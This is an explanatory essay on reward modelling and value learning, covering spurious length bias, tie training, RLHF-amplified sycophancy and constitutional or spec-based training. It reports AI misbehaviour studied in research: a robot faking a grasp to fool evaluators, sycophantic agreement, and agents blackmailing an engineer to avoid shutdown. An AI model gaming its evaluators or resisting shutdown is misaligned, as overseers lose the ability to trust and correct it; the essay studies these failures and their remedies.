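The variety hypothesis predicts that loose signals can push a model towards broader concepts. Emergent misalignment is a warning that the broader concept may not be the intended one. The character that emerges shows up in code, conversation and moral advice, so it is a very broad concept, but the labels were not meant to teach it. The same tendency could be useful if good examples selected a good character, which is part of the hope behind training models on principles and explanations.

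### Do different models learn the same concepts?

If Wentworth's premise is right, models trained in different ways should arrive at similar concepts. Huh and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2024. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether the two kinds of model treated the same items as similar. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models.

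Later studies questioned this result. One found that the trend didn't extend to newer language models, and another found that model size can distort the similarity scores. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 21 generative language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* For each of 1,024 pictures, they compared the ten nearest pictures in a vision model with the ten nearest captions in a language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, so unrelated models would score about 0.01.

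When the captions were good, language models that scored higher on a broad knowledge test again tended to agree more with a vision model. The correlation was 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people, and still 0.59 after the researchers cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. It was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, and too weak to distinguish from chance with another set of short captions. Skill at school mathematics showed no clear relationship with agreement.

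Agreement was more modest than the trend might suggest. On the better captions, a vision model and a language model shared a little over three in ten neighbours, more than CLIP's image and text encoders did. Two models of the same kind shared about five in ten. Herbst and colleagues conclude that vision and language models learn partly shared representations.

This is moderate support for natural abstractions such as trees and cows. It is weaker support for the rest of Wentworth's premise, since people made or chose the training data for all these models, and photographs of objects don't test whether models share a concept of fairness or wellbeing. Even if convergence were stronger, human labels might not select the intended concept. What people say they value is also a regular feature of the world, and it appears in text far more directly than the values behind it. If good predictors all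 converge on the same concepts, they should also converge on the concept of what people say they value, which would still fit human labels better than the concept of their underlying values.

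## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers usually collect human approval as comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developers use many of these choices to train a model that can score any answer, then train an assistant to give answers that score well.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, *r*. To connect scores to choices, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

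P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, while a lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to lower the average of

−ln σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores then train a policy, here the language model that writes the answers. Training raises the average score but subtracts a penalty, *β* times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

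(its probability under the starting model) × exp(*r*/*β*).

With *β* at 1, an answer that scores one point more than another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It turns the last formula round, so that an answer's score is *β* times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it, plus a constant that cancels when two answers share a prompt. Write π for the policy being trained and π₀ for the starting model. The DPO loss for one comparison is

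−ln σ( *β* ln[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − *β* ln[π(loser)/π₀(loser)] ).

### Two sources of spurious weight

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out what a model learns from these losses when its score is a weighted sum of features. For example, accuracy could be the core feature and length the spurious one. In each comparison, the difference in a feature is the winner's value minus the loser's. If the predicted score differences are small, the σ curve is nearly straight, and the learned weights depend only on a few averages of these feature differences.

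Suppose the average squared difference is 1 for both features, and the average product of the two differences is 0.5. Suppose also that winners are ahead by 0.2 on accuracy and 0.15 on length, on average. With unlimited data, the weights, scaled by *β*, solve

*w*(accuracy) + 0.5 *w*(length) = 2 × 0.2,

0.5 *w*(accuracy) + *w*(length) = 2 × 0.15,

which gives 0.333 for accuracy and 0.133 for length.

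Moya and colleagues trace the weight on length to two sources. The first, which they call mean bias, is that winners are longer than losers on average. The second, correlation leakage, comes from the correlation between length and accuracy. In this example, mean bias contributes 0.4 and leakage contributes −0.267. Leakage is negative because the winners' greater accuracy already accounts for some of their extra length. If winners and losers had the same average length, only leakage would remain, and the model would learn to penalise length.

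More comparisons of the same kind only make the estimates of these averages more precise, so the reward model keeps its weight on length. That weight becomes harmful once the link between length and quality weakens or reverses.

### Why a correct model gives length no weight

This result seems to contradict a standard statistical fact. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and ignore length, a model with the right features should give length zero weight with unlimited data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the general version of this fact in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which is that when the formula fits the judges, the best reward model reproduces their choice probabilities exactly. Moya and colleagues even assume that changing only the spurious features never changes anyone's preference.

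The example's arithmetic resolves the conflict. If judges choose by accuracy alone, winners are longer only because length correlates with accuracy. Winners that lead by an average of 0.2 on accuracy then lead by an average of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 on length. Replacing the length lead of 0.15 with 0.1 gives weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0 on length, because mean bias and leakage cancel exactly.

Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning nonzero for all but a vanishingly small set of possible averages. That set includes every case in which the two sources cancel. Exact cancellation would be very unlikely if the averages could take any values, but it always occurs when judges ignore length and follow the formula. Whether the sources cancel in a real case depends on several assumptions.

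First, the judges must ignore the spurious feature. In the original example, winners are longer by 0.15, which is 0.05 more than their accuracy explains. A judge who gave length a weight of 0.133 would produce exactly these averages, and the model would then have reproduced the judge's own preference for length.

The core feature must also be easy to detect. When hedges hid the cows, the model gave some weight to grass even though every label was correct. A reward model can give weight to length in the same way if accuracy is hard to judge from the text. Moya and colleagues trained a neural network on comparisons with this structure. The core features were noisy measures of an answer's quality, and one spurious feature was a much less noisy measure. On a test with the spurious correlations reversed, the network got about 25 per cent of comparisons right, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs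 or 128,000.

Some comparisons have to change one feature without the other. In one of the paper's small simulations, a core feature and the spurious feature always changed together, so no amount of data could show which mattered. The exact cancellation also depends on the shape of the formula, and can fail if people's choices follow a different curve.

Finally, training has to run until the weights converge. When judges ignore length, gradient descent on the example first raises the length weight to about 0.08, by which time the accuracy weight is about 0.25, and then lowers the length weight towards zero. Moya and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in a simulation whose judge used only the core features. After 15,000 steps, the simulation's spurious weights were still larger than the formula predicted.

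The claim that more data can't help is therefore too strong for preference learning in general. It holds when judges share the bias or when the model represents quality only weakly, and both are likely for answers written in ordinary language. In DPO, the weights describe changes from the starting model, so even a perfect result, a weight of zero on length, leaves in place any bias toward long answers that the starting model already had.

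### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. They pick the "winner" of each tie at random and leave the loss unchanged. If the model predicts a score difference of *m* for a tie, its average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ [ln σ(*m*) + ln σ(−*m*)],

which is lowest when *m* is zero. The two answers are equally accurate, so the model can lower this loss only by giving less weight to length.

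Suppose developers add as many ties as there are ordinary comparisons, and the answers in each tie differ by 1 in length and not at all in accuracy. The random labels cancel out on average, so the ties don't favour long or short answers. Their only effect on the two equations is to double the coefficient of *w*(length) in the second:

0.5 *w*(accuracy) + 2 *w*(length) = 2 × 0.15.

| Training data | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
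|---|---|---|
| Judges who ignore length | 0.400 | 0 |
| Judges who favour length | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Judges who favour length, plus one tie per comparison | 0.371 | 0.057 |
| Judges who favour length, plus nine ties per comparison | 0.395 | 0.010 |

Adding ties would change nothing in the first row, because the length weight is already zero. The general proof also requires that adding ties doesn't strengthen the pull towards spurious features through their correlations with other features.

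In the neural-network experiment, making ties a quarter of the training data raised accuracy on the reversed test from about 25 to about 70 per cent. In the language-model experiment, the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct read descriptions of two invented hotels and had to choose the better one for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right answer. Seven other details, including the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, correlated almost perfectly with quality in training.

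| Training data | Same correlations as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties that differ strongly in the spurious details | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With 30% ties whose spurious details follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

In separate runs, the first 10 per cent of ties produced about half of the improvement on the reversed test. The model in the middle row did better when the correlations were reversed than when there were none. A simple leftover weight on the spurious details can't explain this difference.

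The labels in this experiment were all correct, so the model's reliance on lobby sizes did not come from biased judges. But they always favoured the better hotel, whereas under the Bradley-Terry formula the worse of two close options should sometimes win. The model also made only one pass through 5,000 comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that ties help under ordinary training conditions, but it doesn't test whether far more comparisons would also have helped.

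### Choosing which ties to add

Ties take effort to collect and to train on, and the model learns nothing from a tie it already scores as equal. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., October 2026) presents two ways of choosing the most useful ties, both starting from a model trained on ordinary comparisons.

One method estimates each tie's influence, which is how much a little training on it would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. Influence has two factors. The first is tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the score difference that the model wrongly assigns to the tie, and it determines how strongly training on the tie changes the weights. The second measures whether that change is in a useful direction, accounting for how the other weights readjust. Calculating influence exactly requires knowing the spurious features and the curvature of the loss. For neural networks, the method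 estimates the curvature and uses a separate set of ties to measure spurious reliance.

The other method picks the ties with the largest absolute value of *m*. It needs only the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to each answer, not gradients or a list of spurious features. The team proves that this is the best choice on average among methods that use only these score differences, if the spurious differences in the pool of ties follow a suitable bell-shaped distribution.

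Choosing 500 ties by score difference gave 92.1 per cent accuracy on a reversed hotel test, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 ties chosen at random. The second task used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with emojis added mostly to the safe answers in training and mostly to the unsafe ones in the test. Accuracy on that test was 68.4 per cent with ties chosen by score difference and 59.3 per cent with random ties. The influence method, which needs more computation, did about as well on the hotel test and slightly worse on the emoji test.

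Selecting ties by their score difference doesn't require knowing the spurious features, but the people who built the pool knew them. They made each hotel tie by swapping the seven irrelevant details, and each emoji tie by deleting the emojis from the safe answer. If people had instead judged the ties by eye, a large score difference might mean that one answer was better and the judges had missed it. The method would then favour mislabelled pairs, much as selecting examples with a high training loss picks up label errors along with useful examples such as cows on beaches.

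### How agreement grows

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong, often becomes more common after preference training. Shapira and colleagues trace this increase from the judges' choices to the reward model's scores, and from those scores to the policy.

The second step follows from the formula for the best policy, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*r*/*β*) and rescales the total to 1. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(*r*/*β*) over the starting model's answers that agree with the user's false belief, and *m*₀ its average over the answers that don't. If the starting model agrees a share *p* of the time, training changes that share by

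*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*p m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀).

Agreement therefore rises exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. Suppose, for example, that the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time, every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, and *β* is 1. After training, the model agrees 54 per cent of the time. If it had started at 1 per cent, the same scores would have raised that to only 2.7 per cent, so a starting model that is confident of the facts is much less likely to agree after training.

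Gentle training increases agreement only if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Strong training depends more on the best-scoring answers. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 5. Corrections have the higher average, so gentle training reduces agreement. But with *β* at 1, *m*₁ is about 15.7 and *m*₀ about 2.7, and training makes the model much more sycophantic.

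If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the judges' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction is positive. Judges can choose agreement most of the time without meeting this condition. If they prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the remaining pair, they choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall. The average log-odds is still about −0.09, because the strong preference for correction in one pair outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the other nine. If the formula fits badly, the link between the average log-odds and the scores holds only when the judges' bias is large compared with the error of the fit.

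To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

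They then drew several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where endorsements had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The score difference therefore predicted the direction of the change, even though the team had measured it on answers from a different model. Since corrections scored higher on most prompts, preference training need not increase sycophancy overall, but it did increase it in the one comparison they report with a fully trained policy.

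This failure can occur without any statistical error, because a reward model that fits the judges' comparisons perfectly can still pass on their preference for agreement. Judges may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up button, but they haven't tested this.

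They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is *β* ln(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if this is negative. In the example with a one-point difference, the penalty is one point and agreement stays at 30 per cent. The penalty does not reduce the sycophancy the starting model already had. It also requires a detector that can tell endorsement from tact or neutrality, and strong training may produce answers that the detector misclassifies.

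### Reward models that separate causes

Reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores, and policies trained on them become wordy. Earlier fixes targeted length specifically, for instance by giving a reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that developers can't list every feature that a policy might exploit. Their method, CausalRM, tries to separate out the spurious features without needing such a list.

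CausalRM splits the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The reward depends only on the first, "causal" part, and a penalty on the amount of information in that part discourages unnecessary information. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the representation is trained to make this impossible. A third component is trained to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so that neither can become empty.

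Yang and colleagues report that CausalRM improved reward models and the policies trained on them, both on mathematics and in conversation, and made the scores less sensitive to length and sycophancy. It's less clear why the method should find the causes of quality. It learns from ordinary preference labels, and if longer answers usually win, length predicts those labels. Removing predictive information from the other part of the representation would then push length into the "causal" part. The causal part should leave out length only if length adds little once quality is accounted for, and if quality is compact enough to encode. When judges favour length for its own sake, keeping it helps the model predict their labels.

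### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

A penalty on length can also shift the bias to a feature that nobody is monitoring. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this reward bias substitution in their paper of that title. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a standard reward model and subtracted up to eight points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
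|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence that the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

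Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to favour confident answers, so cutting hedges both shortens an answer and tends to raise its reward. Some of the fall in accuracy may have a simpler cause, since a shorter answer leaves less room to work out the facts.

A small calculation shows how the shift can happen. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 1 to length and 1 to confidence, and the starting model's answers vary by the same amount in both. Suppose also that its shorter answers tend to be more confident, with a correlation of −0.5. If the features follow a bell curve and *β* is 1, training raises each of them by

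its own weight − 0.5 × the other feature's weight,

which is 0.5 for both. Now remove the reward for length. Length falls by 0.5, but confidence rises by 1, twice as much as before, although its weight hasn't changed. The reward for length had been holding confidence back. In a starting model whose longer answers were the more confident ones, with a correlation of 0.5, the same repair would lower the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

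The effect of a repair therefore depends on the starting model as well as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a repair worked, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with identical results on the fixed set. After training, the policy improves in two cases and gets worse in the other two, and in one case of each pair it also picks up a new bias.

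In their re-test, a published length correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models on a standard set of prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers to school mathematics problems was 3.6 percentage points less accurate after the correction.

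The team recommends comparing policies trained with and without the repair, from at least two starting models. Testers should measure the quality of the answers along with their length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published repairs the team surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, and none of the papers measured the confidence of the trained policy's answers. Even the full set of tests would miss a shift to a feature they don't measure.

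### What each repair has to know

The repairs differ most in the knowledge they demand before training starts.

| Repair | What developers must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | That length is a problem, and how much length good answers need | Another feature, such as confidence, takes over |
| Agreement penalty | Which prompts contain a false belief, and which answers endorse it | The policy exploits the detector's mistakes |
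| Tie training | Which pairs of answers are equally good | The judges' bias affects what they call equal |
| CausalRM | No particular feature, but the labels must favour quality over its companions | The "causal" part keeps a spurious feature |

Knowing which answers are equally good is the most useful kind of knowledge, because one set of tied pairs can reduce the weight on many spurious features at once, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as the paired answers differ in those features. Moya and colleagues found in simulations that near-ties also work if the answers differ much less in quality than in spurious features.

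Adding ties to the training data requires judges to recognise equal quality, and a bias in their choices will probably affect this judgement too. For example, a judge who gives accuracy a weight of 0.333 and length a weight of 0.133 would consider an answer just as good if it were one unit longer and 0.4 units less accurate. The model trained on this judge's choices already gives such pairs equal scores, so adding them as ties would leave both weights unchanged.

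Ties could still help if someone more careful judged them. An expert who checks every claim might call two answers equally accurate when a hurried rater would prefer the more confident one. Random labels on that pair would reduce the reward model's weight on confidence, even if all the ordinary comparisons came from hurried raters. Expert time is expensive, so it matters that a few hundred well-chosen ties can achieve much of this reduction. The model would still keep its weight on features that also mislead the expert.

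## Sparse feedback and general principles

An expert who compares a few hundred pairs of answers gives accurate but sparse feedback. An instruction such as "do what's best for humanity" applies to every answer a model could give but doesn't settle which one is best. More expert judgements would fix the sparsity if they covered the right cases. Repeating a vague instruction doesn't make it more precise, so the precision has to come from another source.

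### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents before developers used them to train chatbots. A person watched two one- or two-second clips and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A reward model learned to predict these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, while reinforcement learning trained the policy to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model and policy both kept training as new comparisons came in, so the person kept seeing the agent's latest behaviour.

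To get more from each comparison, the team trained several reward models on different samples of the data and asked for comparisons of the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. The method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

One simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post about the same work, reports that they also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, and that the resulting flip was less elegant. Comparisons suit this task well because a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define.

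Another robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. More comparisons from the same camera would have rewarded the trick more often. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

### How many reward functions survive

A comparison reveals only that one clip deserves a higher total reward than the other. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights *w* and feature totals *φ*, choosing clip A over clip B means that

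*w* · (*φ*(A) − *φ*(B)) > 0.

Each comparison therefore divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. After 900 comparisons, a whole region of weights is still consistent with every choice.

Suppose a wrong reward function misorders one pair of clips in a hundred. The chance that it agrees with 900 random, correctly judged comparisons is 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.012 per cent. But among a million different functions with this error rate, about 118 should agree with all 900. A function that misorders one pair in a thousand has a 41 per cent chance of agreeing with them all, and one that goes wrong only in situations missing from the clips will always agree.

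Such situations may appear later even if they are absent from the clips, because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever earns the most reward. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies.

### A spoon behind the patient's head

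*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested whether far more comparisons would solve the problem. Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the cause of a reward rather than on the cause itself. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it happens during reward learning.

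For each simulated task, the team started with a policy trained on the true reward. They replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones to produce runs of varying quality, then used the true reward to label every pair of runs without error. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a new policy on the model's scores for a million steps.

| | Moving an arm to a target | Feeding a patient | Scratching an itch |
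|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 780 comparisons | 4.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Success after 7,140 comparisons | 5.3% | 43.7% | 0.3% |
| Success after 52,326 comparisons | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success when trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy of the reward model on new comparisons, largest set | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |

With the largest set, the reward models scored the new policies higher than they scored the policies trained on the true reward. Reinforcement learning had therefore worked as it should, and the fault was in the reward models.

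In nearly all the feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let *d* be its distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. A simple version of the right reward is −|*d*|, which is highest at the mouth. As long as *d* is positive, −*d* gives the same scores. But 20 centimetres past the mouth, −|*d*| is −20 while −*d* is +20. The reward model had learned something like −*d*, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. Removing irrelevant inputs couldn't fix this, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is a core feature.

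Removing irrelevant inputs did help with the arm that had to reach a target. The reward model had given the arm's speed a small positive weight because speed was slightly correlated with reward in training. The policy had then spun the arm much faster than in any training run, so even the small weight produced a large score.

These datasets were less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. The team got 52,326 comparisons by pairing up just 324 runs. Since the labels contain no errors, they all follow from a single ranking of those runs, which takes at most about 2,240 bits to record. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of too little variety in behaviour than about the effects of too few labels.

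A simulated judge that sometimes chose the worse run mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of pairs, but these errors sharply reduced the policies' performance, even though the reward models' accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. Leaving out information also reduced performance. When the feeding robot's reward model had no data about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time. A policy that also lacked this data but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time.

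In a running task called HalfCheetah, the reward model was roughly right once it had at least 7,140 comparisons, probably because the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. When the intended concept is this simple, collecting more comparisons can be enough for the model to learn it.

Collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, should help in the spoon example, because a person would soon see the spoon pass the patient's head and would object. It doesn't help with the false grasp, which the evaluators saw and approved.

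### Shaping desires too little or too much

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes this tension for a hypothetical future AI modelled on the brain. The AI has two learning processes. One updates its beliefs, as when a person hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates its desires to fit a reward, as when someone tries a new activity and enjoys it.

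The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward, including its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the AI could learn to force people to approve. Developers could prevent this by stopping the updates early, but then the AI's desires would depend on which ones it happened to acquire first. The AI would also have to apply half-formed concepts to situations that nobody had given feedback on, which Byrnes considers the more serious danger of stopping early.

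The feeding robot had too little shaping, and a few comparisons involving a spoon behind a head would have corrected its behavior. More shaping of the grasping robot with the same camera, however, would only have made its trick more convincing.

Wentworth's window argument is that feedback can be good enough to select human values but too noisy to reveal the raters' habits. This depends on there being a point to stop training after the model has learned the values but before it has learned the habits. Byrnes doubts that such a point always exists. His example is a pair of rules, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, so the first is not obviously simpler. The second is also more closely tied to feedback, because people get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them. Training would then teach the second rule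 first, and stopping early wouldn't help.

Byrnes focuses on preventing only some updates. He suggests that people learn compassion from others who are physically present, but don't unlearn it each time they could harm an absent friend without consequences. On his account, the brain updates this part of its judgement only when its senses detect another person.

Even a good concept may not extend well to new situations. When people ask whether some strange future would count as "human flourishing", they consult their own moral reactions. Byrnes argues that an AI without such reactions would have only a loose bundle of associations, which could conflict in a new kind of case. A commenter replied that models like Claude already reason about unusual cases, using moral intuitions they learned from text and later training. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection, and argues that these cases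 aren't really new to a model trained on plenty of science fiction. Testing current models can't settle this disagreement, because any test that people can describe may resemble something people have already written about.

### One principle or many

Developers have tried training models on a concept about as vague as human flourishing. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a language model compares two answers according to a written principle, and its choices train a preference model, or reward model. This produces many judgements even when the principle is vague.

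*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared specific principles with a general one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The team wrote four specific principles to target each of five traits: a model's stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, its taste for risk, and its insistence on having its own identity.

The preference model trained on the general principle was slightly worse at spotting the unwanted traits than the one trained on the specific principles. It detected ordinary harmful content better than a preference model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Paid raters judged an assistant trained with it to be almost as harmless as one trained with more specific rules, and the assistant expressed much less desire for power.

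The general principle worked well only with large models, which suggests that it selected a concept they had already learned. But Kundu and colleagues found that specific principles gave finer control over particular harms. They acknowledge that a short principle leaves important questions about values to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues that the model interprets "good for humanity" based on its training data and may favour the perspectives most common there, and that developers may not notice this bias before they release the model.

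These tests also measured models' stated preferences. A model can output that it has no interest in power and still behave badly when it can use an email account to pursue a goal.

### The right action for a reason

In 2025 tests set in fictional workplaces, AI agents from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 mainly to the fact that nearly all of its training in good conduct used ordinary chats, not tasks in which it acted through software tools. They suggest that Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

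Researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing. They then generated new answers to such dilemmas with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples but discussed its ethical reasons more often in the second.

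| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on three kinds of test dilemma |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas with the right action, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same method, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

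The advice data was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training on it still worked as well as training on the larger set of similar dilemmas, with about 1/28 as many tokens. It also gave the best results on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret, because in the final rewrite Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why). This could have improved the reasons, the advice or the tone. The comparison between the two sets of similar dilemmas is better evidence that reasons matter, because the assistant refused to misbehave in both. But the extra instructions could also have changed other things about the answers.

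Training a model on dilemmas like those in a test also makes the test less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat training helped too, even though the assistant never needed the tools.

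### The same cheeses and different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on generated documents about the spec and the reasons for it.

Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B received different specs. One spec explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, as a preference for affordable things, and the other explained them as a liking for American things. Both copies then had the same fine-tuning on chats about cheese. Afterwards, the copy with the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the copy with the pro-American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

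Bayes' rule explains why the cheese examples couldn't have decided between the two values:

odds after the examples = odds before × P(examples | affordability) / P(examples | America).

Both values predict the same cheeses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many example chats there are. The documents change the odds before the model sees those chats. Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the result fits it well. The chats still had an effect, since models trained on the documents without them adopted the values less strongly.

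Li and colleagues then used a spec about self-preservation that explained, among other things, how fear of shutdown can distort judgement. They fine-tuned models on short conversations and tested them as email agents that learned they might be replaced.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Spec documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

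The percentages are rates of harmful actions. With the documents, models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to get the same result. On Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning with written reasoning worked as well once there were enough examples, and both methods brought the rate close to zero. The documents may therefore be most useful when examples are scarce, though a harder test might still have shown a difference between the two methods.

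To compare rules with reasons, the team wrote three specs containing the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules of about the same length as the reasons. Both additions reduced harmful actions. Reasons did more than subrules to prevent what the team calls policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 20 per cent with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. In Qwen3-32B, it was 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

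### Stories that made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The experiment compared three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another was trained on documents about AIs that behave badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training.

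On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, although the differences were small. On most chat tests, the copy trained on good behaviour scored about the same as the copy trained on bad behaviour, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The good examples helped on a blackmail test, but the copy trained on bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. On tests of the models as agents, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

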